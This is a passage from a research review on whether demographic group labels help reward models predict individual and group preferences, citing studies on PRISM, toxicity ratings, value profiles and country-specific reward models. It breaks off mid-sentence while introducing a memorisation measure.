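The calculation depends on how much members of a group vary. Beta(60, 40) also has a mean of 0.6 but implies that nearly everyone in P is close to that mean, so ten choices would move the estimate only to 0.56. Beta(0.6, 0.4) implies that most members strongly favour one style or the other, and the same ten choices would move the estimate to 0.24. A developer who assumes too little variation will flatten the group by applying its average even to people whose own choices contradict it. The only safeguard is to estimate the variation, τ², from people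 who have made many choices.

Raj tested partial pooling on PRISM, where participants use the rating scale differently. For each of 1,394 people, he fitted a line that converts a shared reward model's scores into that person's ratings, then pulled the line towards the population average. The typical error on unseen ratings was 25.5 points with a single line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with partial pooling. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line. Partial pooling did slightly worse than the single line with about three ratings per person, but better from five onwards. It improved the predicted ratings but left the accuracy of predicted choices at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale does not change which answer scores highest.

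Raj also points out that partial pooling can disadvantage minorities. It pulls the estimates for people with few ratings hardest towards the average, and if these people come mostly from underrepresented groups, that average mainly reflects the majority's preferences. A group label could help here, because the system could pull their estimates towards their own group's average instead. Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the group's average is. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), which studies the same trade-off for estimates from several groups, concludes that pooling is most likely to reduce error when a group's own estimate is noisy and the average it moves towards is close to the truth.

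### Finer groups and fewer annotators

Narrower groups should have more similar members, which would move variation from the within-group term of the decomposition to the between-group term. But they also have fewer annotators. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so PRISM's 1,500 participants would average 750 per group with one attribute, about 47 with five and about 12 with seven.

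When a group has few annotators, a reward model can easily get even its majority preference wrong. Suppose again that 60% of a group prefers the formal answer, and each annotator judges one pair. With 101 annotators, the chance that most of them choose the informal answer is about 2%. With 31 annotators, the number of Muslims in PRISM, it is about 13%, and with five, the number of Hindus, it is 32%. If by chance only two of five annotators choose the formal answer, a reward model that fits them exactly learns a 40% preference for it. Training with a β of 0.1 then amplifies this false group difference, so the group gets the formal answer 1.7% of the time, although most of its members want it.

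Collecting more choices from the same few people does little to improve an estimate of the group's average. If group members vary according to a Beta(6, 4) distribution, the estimate is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 choices from 1,000 people, but by about 7 points with 1,000 choices from five people, because those five may be unusual.

Partial pooling can also protect small groups from such errors. Here τ² measures how much the true group averages vary, V measures the noise in one group's average, and the formula pulls a small group's average towards the population average. This shrinks real differences as well as those that arose by chance, and it shrinks them most in the smallest groups. Only more annotators from the group can reduce both errors.

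A model that adds a separate adjustment for each attribute avoids splitting people into tiny groups, but it can make predictions worse for people with particular combinations of attributes. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) built a model of this kind to screen people for sleep apnoea. Adding sex and age group lowered its overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women aged 60 and over and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

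Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions that a model with group labels should meet. Every group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would from a model without labels, and at least as accurate as it would by reporting another group's label. If a model fails either condition for some group, members of that group would do better to withhold their label or lie about it.

Checking the first condition requires a large sample. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the smallest groups in which any test could reliably show that a label helps every group. To confirm a 10-point gain in accuracy in every group, with at most a 25% chance of a wrong verdict in the worst case (a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time), a developer needs at least 111 people in each of the two groups defined by one yes-or-no attribute.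 Seven such attributes require at least 489 people in each of 128 groups, or more than 62,000 in total. For a one-point gain, a sample of 100 people with a single attribute leaves the worst-case chance of error above 40%.

### Group differences that do not come from taste

Even a large and precisely estimated difference between groups may come entirely from the questions their members ask rather than from their tastes. Suppose that in both P and Q, 80% of people prefer a formal answer to a question about work, but only 20% do for a question about leisure. If two thirds of P's prompts concern work and only one third of Q's do, then P chooses the formal answer 60% of the time and Q 40%. These are the same numbers as before, and the label again explains 4% of the variance, even though members of P and Q are equally likely to prefer a formal answer when they ask the same question.

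A reward model also receives the prompt, so it could learn that work questions call for formal answers and ignore the group label. This is most likely if both groups ask plenty of both kinds of question. If nearly all the work questions come from P, the data cannot show whether the topic or the group explains the choices, and the model may attribute them to the group. If it does, a member of Q who asks about work would get an informal answer. The most direct check is to have both groups judge the same prompts and answers, as Community Alignment does for some of its prompts.

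Recruitment can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of each group works in an office, and office workers prefer formal answers 80% of the time while other people prefer them 20% of the time. Both groups then prefer formal answers 50% of the time on average. But if two thirds of the annotators from P are office workers and only one third of those from Q are, the sample averages will again be 60% and 40%. Giving everyone the same prompts would not reveal this error. A developer who recorded annotators' occupations could reweight the sample, but can't correct for a trait that wasn't recorded.

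Groups may also differ in how consistently their members choose. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the difference between two scores by a number for the annotator's reliability. Suppose P and Q both value the formal answer 1.39 points above the informal one, a difference that would normally lead 80% of annotators to choose it. If annotators from Q are half as reliable, perhaps because they are working in a second language, only 67% of them will choose it. A reward model with a group label would then underestimate how much Q values formality. Comparisons alone often cannot separate weak preferences from unreliable choices, although asking people to judge the same pair twice would help.

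### When conditioning repairs erasure

Conditioning on a group label works best when the group's members mostly agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. For example, such a group might make up 2% of the population, with 10% of its members preferring the formal answer, compared with 60% of other people. The label would then explain 2% of the variance in preferences and raise overall accuracy from 59% to 60.6%, so it would look almost useless by either measure.

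The label mainly helps the small group. A pooled reward model with a β of 0.1 leads the chat model to give everyone the formal answer 97% of the time, so members of the small group get the answer they prefer only 12% of the time. With the label, they get it 90% of the time, and little changes for the rest of the population. Developers who want to know whether conditioning repairs erasure therefore need to measure accuracy separately for each group, because an average over everyone will hide the result.

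This repair requires enough annotators from the group to establish what its members want, a difference that persists when other people judge the same prompts, and labels for both the annotators and the user. The disagreement must also correlate with a recorded label. If the 2% were people who dislike formal language for reasons unrelated to age, gender or country, conditioning on those attributes would serve them no better than pooling did.

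Even when conditioning works for the small group as a whole, the one in ten members who prefer the formal answer almost never get it. The system can correct this by learning from each person's own choices. If it starts with the group's rate of 10% and gives that rate the weight of ten choices, its estimate of a person's preference for the formal answer passes 50% once they have chosen it nine times in a row.

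## Predicting individual ratings from demographics

Ratings of single texts are the cleanest test of how well group labels predict individuals. Several annotators rate the same comment or email on the same scale, so differences in their ratings can't come from choosing different topics, as they can in PRISM. Predicting these ratings is also similar to a reward model's task, which is to predict a number for a text.

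Much of this research uses a dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. About 17,000 US annotators rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each comment has about five ratings, and each annotator gave about 20. The annotators also reported their demographics and answered a short survey about toxic content and their internet use. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these ratings, mostly because they were studying different questions.

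### Gains from demographics and survey answers

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to predict each annotator's rating of each comment. The model's input could include a sentence describing the annotator's demographics (race, gender, age, education, politics, religion, sexuality and whether they had children). Another sentence could give their survey answers, such as which kinds of sites they used, whether toxic comments had ever targeted them and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

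| Input in addition to the comment | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| An ID number for the annotator | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID number | 0.74 |

Demographics reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 10%, and demographics and survey answers together reduced it by 22%. A second model predicted which group a comment attacked, so that the first could predict how annotators from that group would rate it. With demographics and survey answers, the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59 points. This is encouraging for efforts to prevent minority erasure, because the people a comment attacks are often a small share of its annotators.

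Fleisig and colleagues also tested how few questions they could ask annotators, which matters for privacy. They first trained models on the comment and one fact about the annotator. The most useful fact was whether the annotator thought toxic comments were a problem (an error of 0.87), followed by race (0.88) and the importance of religion (0.92). Gender, education and political leaning each gave an error of 1.0. They then started combining facts, adding the most helpful one at each step. Race, the opinion about toxic comments and the types of social media used were enough to reach an error of 0.79, the same as with the full demographics.

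The paper did not test why race and the opinion about toxic comments improved the predictions most. The opinion question is close to the task, since people who consider toxic comments a serious problem probably also rate more comments as toxic. Race may matter because many of the comments attack people for their race, and earlier studies found that white and non-white annotators perceive racist language differently.

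The ranking is shaky, however. Race alone did no better than the comment alone. Adding gender raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, although a well-trained model could have ignored it. This suggests that some models trained less successfully than others. The 0.12 increase is larger than the 0.09 reduction in error from using the full demographics.

### Group labels for annotators the model already knows

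In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues used the same dataset to ask whether a group label adds anything once a model has learned from an annotator's own ratings. They took 111,780 ratings from 5,002 people, reduced them to "toxic" or "not toxic", and compared three models:

1. The baseline had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings.
2. The demographic model added a layer for each group, such as each age band, between the language model and the annotators' own layers.
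3. The control had the same group layers but assigned annotators to groups at random.

The control matters because extra layers can improve a model simply by making it larger. If real groups help no more than random ones, the improvement does not come from demographics.

Group layers made no statistically significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. On an accuracy measure called F1, where 100 is perfect, all three models scored between 67.6 and 68.0 for men and between 62.2 and 62.5 for women. The results for small groups were too noisy to interpret. The sample had only 23 non-binary annotators, and the models' scores for them varied by six or seven points between test runs.

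This is compatible with the gains Fleisig and colleagues found, because a demographic label matters most when a model has no other information about a person. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested only one attribute at a time and left out race and politics. They suggested that single attributes might be too coarse, since being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education.

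### How much disagreement demographics explain

A regression can estimate how much demographic labels could improve predictions of ratings before anyone trains a language model. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regressions to predict ratings in each of ten annotation datasets from "persona variables", meaning demographics and, where a dataset had them, attitudes and behaviour. Each regression gave every text its own baseline, to separate differences between annotators from differences between texts.

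Persona variables explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings. Hu and Collier give 1.4% as the lowest figure, although their table lists 0.5% for one dataset. In a 2012 US election survey, persona variables explained 71.9% of the variation in how people voted.

These figures are not quite comparable, because everyone in the survey answered the same question, while much of the variation in ratings comes from some texts being worse than others. The last column of this table, calculated from Hu and Collier's results, removes the variation between texts. It shows the share of disagreement about the same text that persona variables explain.

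| What people judged | Persona variables | Share of all variation | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments (the 2021 dataset) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |
| Whether an action is socially acceptable | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Social bias in online posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 11% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
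| Politeness of work emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Whether an action is socially acceptable (volunteers in 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5% | 1% |
| Presidential vote | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | 71.9% |

Even after this correction, the highest share for any of the ten datasets is 15%, so votes are much easier to predict. Hu and Collier attribute this to polarisation, which makes Americans vote more consistently with their social groups, and to hateful tweets being more open to personal interpretation. The survey variables also included attitudes, so the result does not show that demographics alone predict votes this well. The toxicity data included attitudes and behaviour too, yet most of the disagreement remained unexplained. The regression also ignores combinations of attributes, so a more flexible model might explain more.

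Hu and Collier then gave the same variables to language models in prompts. Across 42 combinations of survey questions and sets of variables, their best model captured about 81% of the variance that a trained regression could explain. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the prompted models' predictions often explained none of it.

Prompting also helped little on annotation tasks. On a sample of the toxicity data, adding a persona reduced the average error of six models from 2023 by 0.22 points, but most of the improvement came from models that had done badly without one. The error of GPT-4, the most accurate of the six, rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes can reduce agreement between language models and people.

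### Profiles that identify the annotator

A model can also appear to learn from demographics when it is recognising individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 US annotators, covering the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B, using the kind of output layer common in reward models. They gave it either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

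They first tested the models on new texts rated by annotators who also appeared in the training data. Demographics improved predictions on all five tasks, but ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to ID numbers brought no substantial further improvement. They then repeated the experiment with annotators who were not in the training data. These annotators' ID numbers could not help, since the models had never seen them. Demographics should still have helped if the models had learned how groups differ, but the gain almost disappeared.

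A rare combination of attributes can identify a single annotator. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators are white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one is a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. If he tends to give high ratings, a model can learn to predict high ratings for his profile and do well on the rest of his ratings. But it has learned only how one man rates, and another Black college graduate in his sixties may rate quite differently.

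To check this explanation, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators with unique demographic profiles to those with the most common ones. Demographics helped most for the unique profiles and brought no consistent gain for the common ones. They acknowledge that this could instead be because people with rare profiles have had unusual experiences that shape their ratings. But that would not explain why the gain almost vanished for new annotators.

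The experiment may still understate how much demographic labels can help prediction. In the test with new annotators, the model learned from only 86 people's safety ratings and 183 people's offensiveness ratings, which is very few for learning how four attributes combine. The sentiment task had 1,036 training annotators and also showed no clear gain, but all of them were over 50. None of the tasks included politics or religion.

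This result casts doubt on part of the earlier evidence. Fleisig and colleagues split their data by comment, so a typical test annotator would have had about 18 other ratings in the training data. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person. Their best model, with an error of 0.69, could therefore have identified many annotators from their answers.

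Adding ID numbers made that model worse, but this does not rule out that it recognized individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model made poor use of meaningless numbers. They note that on the same data, the error of jury learning, which stores a vector for each annotator, fell from 0.81 with demographics alone to 0.61 with demographics and annotator IDs.

Recognizing individual annotators cannot explain the whole gain, though. The model with only one demographic label (race) and two other answers (the opinion about toxic comments and social media use) still reached 0.79. Those three answers divide the annotators into groups averaging 31 people, too many to single out most individuals.

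Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reopened the dispute by combining all of an annotator's attributes in one input. On the 2021 toxicity data, their best model had an F1 score of 64.5, compared with 54.3 for a model with a separate output layer for each annotator and 48.6 for a model given only the text. They argue, reasonably, that the 2023 experiment found no benefit because about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each annotator.

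However, the benefit of demographics is much smaller than these scores suggest. Zhang and Çöltekin trained the text-only model on the majority verdict for each text, but trained the other models on individual ratings. They also tried three methods of turning text into numbers, and the text-only model did unusually badly with the method used for their main results. When each model used the method that worked best for it, demographics improved the score by about 3 points on toxicity, instead of 16, and by about 2 points on a second dataset of hate speech, instead of 31.

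The model could also have recognized individual annotators in the test, since nearly all of those in the hate speech data, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity data, had other ratings in the training set. The results show that combined attributes can be useful inputs, but not that the model learned anything about groups that would apply to new people.

### Past ratings and value profiles

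A person's own ratings usually predict their next rating better than any demographic label does. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) compared how well different kinds of self-disclosed facts predicted people's verdicts on social norms on Reddit. Demographics were the most useful kind, but five of a person's own comments on similar situations worked better.

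A few past ratings can also be turned into a value profile, a short text describing what a person values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, created and tested such profiles in three steps:

1. They set aside some of a person's ratings and asked a language model to describe the values that would explain them.
2. They trained a second language model to predict the person's other ratings from this description.
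3. They tested the second model on people whose ratings it had not seen in training, and compared value profiles with demographics, with the original ratings and with no information about the person.

They measured how much each kind of information g(R) about a rater R improved the predictions:

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g(R))$$

Here X is the text, Y is the rating and H is the model's average loss. For example, if information about the rater raises the predicted probability of the actual rating from 50% to 60%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, and this drop of 0.18 is the value of the information.

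Past ratings were the most informative. Value profiles preserved over 70% of that information in all four of the larger datasets, and demographics generally added little. In one of the four, a sample of the 2021 toxicity data with 18 demographic variables, demographics improved predictions for new annotators only minimally. This agrees with what Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025, and makes it more likely that part of the earlier gains on the same dataset came from recognizing individual annotators.

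The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys, where the demographics included political affiliation and were therefore more informative than value profiles. As with votes in Hu and Collier's study, a demographic label predicts answers well when it is closely related to the question.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few groups by value profile. For chatbot safety, two groups preserved 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than country did. One group tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it. A division into four groups cut across every demographic category almost evenly. For the opinion surveys, where political division mattered, the method produced one group made up almost entirely of conservatives, even though it had no access to political labels.

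Value profiles have an advantage in this comparison because the language model writes them from the person's own ratings on the same task. They may partly reflect how severely that person rates. Like other methods that learn from past choices, they don't work for someone who has rated nothing, unless that person describes their own values. Predictions were generally best with both value profiles and demographics. The comparison with demographics rests mainly on three datasets. In a fourth, the "raters" were abstract values instead of people, and two smaller datasets, including PRISM, gave noisy results.

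More specific questions also tend to predict ratings better than general ones. *Who and What?* divided a set of toxicity ratings into three parts and found only two annotator characteristics that predicted ratings in all of them: whether the annotator was fine with seeing that particular post, and whether they thought it should be removed. Asking about either is close to asking for the rating itself, so it would save a developer little effort. The opinion question that Fleisig and colleagues found most useful is a better compromise, because each annotator has to answer it only once.

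### Individual ratings and group averages

Demographics look more useful when the aim is to predict an average. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* argues that this explains part of the conflict between earlier studies. The error in predicting the average rating of n people has two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{error in the predicted group rate} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

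The second part comes from differences between individuals that demographics can't explain, and it shrinks as n grows. In the earlier example with groups P and Q, the label reduces the squared error for individual choices from 0.25 to 0.24 by removing the 0.01 error in the predicted group rate. For the average of 24 members of one group, individual differences add 0.24/24 = 0.01, so the error is 0.02 without the label and 0.01 with it. The label removes the same 0.01 in both cases, which is 4% of the error for individuals and half of the error for the average.

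The experiments, which used three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings, followed this pattern. Some models also had to reason about how an annotator's demographics might affect that person's reaction. For individual ratings, adding demographics left prompted models at about 59% accuracy and made trained models slightly less accurate. For the average rating of a text, adding demographics and reasoning reduced squared error from 0.191 to 0.128 for prompted models and from 0.120 to 0.075 for trained models.

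No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about the same text in any of these datasets. Pairs of annotators from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points in how often they agreed. These figures are in line with Hu and Collier's, so the 2026 results do not overturn the finding that demographics are weak predictors of individual ratings.

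Some of the improvement in averages may come from giving the model a different input for each annotator, rather than from knowledge about groups. Without demographics, the model gets the same input for every annotator of a text, so it tends to predict the same "yes" or "no" for all of them, and the average is near 0 or 1. Any detail that varies between annotators would spread out the predictions and bring the average closer to people's mixed opinions. Assigning demographic labels at random, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would show how much of the gain depends on correct labels.

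There is separate evidence that the models contain some information about groups. When they reasoned about demographics, they could partly predict which groups tend to find texts more offensive than average. They were much worse at predicting how a group's reaction to a particular text would differ from this general tendency. Only the prompted models with reasoning did significantly better than chance, and by less than 4 percentage points.

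When a reward model compares two answers, a group's general tendency to rate more severely cancels out, so only the reaction to each particular text matters.

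## Reward models and chat models trained or prompted with group labels

Demographics could easily predict preferences between chatbot answers less well than they predicted ratings of single texts, because how harshly a group rates overall does not affect which of two answers its members prefer. Some researchers have tested this on choices that PRISM participants had already made. Others have trained models on one group's data or asked people to judge the resulting chat models.

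### Demographic profiles in a judge's prompt

Ryan and colleagues tested profiles on PRISM pairs where the choice should depend on the person choosing. They dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings and people with fewer than five pairs, and had a language model select prompts on which tastes could plausibly differ. They then kept only pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly. This left 16,705 pairs from 723 people, 378 of whom served as test users.

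The table shows how often each method picked the answer the person had preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. The 95% margins of error are about 1.2 percentage points for the LLM judges and GPO, and about 1.7 for the other methods.

| Method | Information about the person | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge | Demographic profile | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
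| LLM judge | Description written from past choices | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| LLM judge | Examples of past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| GPO | Past choices | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | Past choices | 58.3% | 58.2% | Not tested |
| PAL | Past choices | 56.8% | 54.2% | Not tested |
| Pooled reward model | None | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

The demographic profile improved the smallest judge by 3.3 points and the middle one by 1.3, but worsened the largest by half a point. Only the smallest judge's gain is clearly larger than the margins of error. If the profiles contained much usable information about taste, the largest model should have gained the most. Hu and Collier found something similar with toxicity ratings, where personas mainly helped models that had done badly without them.

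Even the gain for the smallest judge may not come from the demographics, because the prompts also differed. The judge without a profile reasoned step by step before choosing, while the judge with a profile used the prompt that Dong and colleagues designed. Giving the judge another participant's profile in the same prompt would separate the effect of the demographics from the effect of the prompt.

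Ryan and colleagues conclude that a person's past choices are more useful than their demographics. That holds for VPL at both sizes and for the largest judge, which gained 3.4 points from examples. But the smallest judge did better with a demographic profile than with examples, and GPO at the smallest size and PAL at the middle size matched the profile. The written descriptions, which resemble value profiles, helped little without examples.

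The pooled reward model, which was trained on everybody's choices and had no information about the individual user, beat every personalised method. It had somewhat of an advantage, because it does not need several choices from each user and so could train on the unfiltered dataset, and because the filter had selected pairs that LLM judges in particular find difficult. Still, adding descriptions of the users to this reward model changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points, all within the margins of error.

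A stronger judge model still has difficulty predicting which answer a person prefers. In tests Ryan and colleagues ran in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, picked the preferred answer 56.5% of the time with no information about the person and 57.8% with a description and examples.

### Demographics and the choices of new people

Contested pairs are a small and unusual part of what a reward model scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 opening answers from nearly all PRISM conversations, rated by 1,396 people. Their deliberately simple pooled model predicted ratings from measurable features of an answer, such as its length, use of lists, relevance to the prompt and any refusal language, along with the identity of the chat model that wrote it.

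Chen and colleagues tested the model on people whose ratings were not used to fit it. Orlikowski and colleagues had found in 2025 that the benefit of demographics almost disappeared in this kind of test. The pooled model ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues then added one kind of information at a time.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
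|---|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add how important the person said seven qualities were | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add the person's taste for particular chat models | +0.13 | −0.04 to +0.30 |
| Add the person's requests in written feedback | +0.13 | +0.02 to +0.24 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | +0.73 to +1.52 |

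Predictions got worse when Chen and colleagues added demographics together with measures of experience, so the loss may not be due to demographics alone. The model probably overfit. It had fewer than 1,200 people to learn from, and it picked up differences between groups that did not hold for other people. A reward model would also have to avoid overfitting, which is harder with far more parameters.

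People still want different things. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, and an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher on average. But people differed consistently in how much length mattered to them. On a standardised scale, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer when the other features are equal.

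Individual preferences are hard to estimate from this data. Participants held a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with weights estimated from the other half (0.02 on average). Chen and colleagues simulated the same design with real differences between people, set to the estimated size, and got correlations nearly as low. The tiny gains from personal information therefore reflect short conversation histories at least as much as similar tastes.

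Asking people directly worked better, provided the question was concrete. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. The relative importance people assigned to abstract qualities such as creativity or safety did not predict how much weight they gave length. A developer deciding how long answers should be would therefore probably learn more by asking about length than about age or education.

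The study covers chat models from 2023 instructed to keep their answers under 50 words, so length may matter differently for current models. Its simple features also cannot capture how a group reacts to the substance of an argument.

### Demographics and the use of the rating scale

Groups could also differ in how they use the rating scale. Raj fitted a line to each PRISM participant's ratings. The line's offset is higher for people who rate everything generously, and its slope is steeper for people who spread their ratings widely.

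Raj tested whether six attributes, including age, gender, region and education, explained either number. After he corrected for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets. He estimates that the standard deviation of offsets between people is about 11 points. With roughly equal numbers of women and men, that 1.8% corresponds to an average gap of about 3 points on the 100-point scale.

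A developer who corrected ratings by group would therefore miss nearly all the variation between individuals. But the finding concerns only the rating scale, so Raj's test cannot show whether women and men prefer different answers.

### Training separate models on each group's ratings

Group data can affect a model even when it predicts individuals' ratings weakly. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a chat model without safety filtering. All groups rated answers from the same set of 1,761, so topic choice cannot explain differences between the groups.

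Men rated the answers 18% lower on toxicity than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe differences in odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They repeated this with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

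| Comparison | Quality | Average difference between the models | Agreement on toxicity within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.38 and 0.38 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.39 and 0.33 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.35 and 0.44 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues reported them as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. For comparison, fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's model and the men's.

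The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Values between 0.33 and 0.44 are low, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings learned from people who often disagreed with one another. Any single "conservative" standard of toxicity it acquired would not reflect the differences within the group.

Black and conservative participants gave the answers higher scores for emotional awareness, but, unexpectedly, the models trained on their ratings produced answers that scored lower. One explanation is that generous raters mark more of the existing answers as good enough, so a model trained on their ratings learns a lower standard. However, GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against human experts, who agreed with 85% of them, but not against the groups themselves.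 Black participants might have found the model trained on their ratings more emotionally aware than the model it was compared with.

The agreement across seven base models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven learned from the same raters. It rules out a quirk of one base model, but the result could still depend on who happened to take part. Randomly splitting the raters into two groups and training a model on each group's ratings would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

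The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority verdict on each answer and 0.039 for only the answers with unanimous ratings. Majority verdicts provided fewer training examples, but that alone may not explain their smaller effect, because average ratings also provided fewer examples and lowered toxicity by 0.229. A developer can keep dissenting judgments in the data without knowing anyone's race or politics, although lower toxicity does not by itself show that the dissenters got the answers they wanted.

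### Reward models for single countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from two existing reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Tülu 3, and fine-tuned a copy for each country.

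Their own method, SCPO, uses the original reward model as a stand-in for mainstream preferences. It has two steps, which can also operate separately:

1. Filtering removes pairs on which the original model already agrees with the country's annotator, on the theory that such pairs reveal nothing distinctive about the country.
2. Weighting reduces the influence of pairs on which the original model strongly disagrees with the annotator, since these are more likely to be errors or extreme opinions.

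If y_w is the answer the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one and r_glo is the original model's score, the weight of a pair in the training loss is

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(x, y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x, y_l))/T},\; 1\right)$$

where T controls how quickly the weight falls. With T set to 1, a pair keeps 61% of its weight if the original model puts the rejected answer half a point ahead, and 14% if it puts that answer two points ahead.

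The table gives the average accuracy across the seven countries, on choices by people who were not in the training data.

| Reward model | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best version of SCPO | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Filtering without weighting | 46.9% | 39.1% |

Training on country data improved OpenAssistant, the weaker model, by 3.6 points, and SCPO added another 1.3. Tülu 3 gained less than half a point in total. Training on Mexican data raised OpenAssistant's accuracy for Mexico from 51.6% to 60.9%, but raised Tülu 3's only to 52.2%. A strong preference shared by Mexicans should have helped both models. For South Africa, fine-tuning lowered OpenAssistant's accuracy from 64.1% to 61.8%.

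These figures come from very few people. PRISM has between 47 and 91 participants born in each of the seven countries, and Oh and colleagues reserved 15% of them for testing, or roughly 7 to 14 people per country. A few participants with unusual tastes could shift a country's result by several points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain has to do with countries. PRISM conversations tend to have short answers and many controversial subjects, and OpenAssistant may have just adapted to that style. The baselines do not include a model fine-tuned on PRISM participants from every country, which would have shown the size of this effect. Testing the Chilean model on Australians would be another simple check.

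The results for filtering alone show how a method can create a false group difference. The models trained only on disagreements did worse than guessing on the full test set because they had learned to reverse the original OpenAssistant model's judgments. That model's scores contradicted about 41% of the choices in these countries, and many of those contradictions must be ordinary errors or individual tastes unrelated to nationality. Treating them all as national preferences makes each country's people seem far more unusual than they are.

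Weighting corrects most of this. Oh and colleagues avoid describing the disagreements as authentic cultural values. They also warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country and that English-language data may not represent what Chileans or Israelis prefer in their own languages.

### A group signal that came with recruitment

Group differences can affect a reward model that receives no labels, because people reveal something about themselves in their prompts and choices. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such effects in PRISM and in an English-language part of Community Alignment with about 770 annotators. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the annotators, so that each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. Their measure of memorisation for a pair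 is

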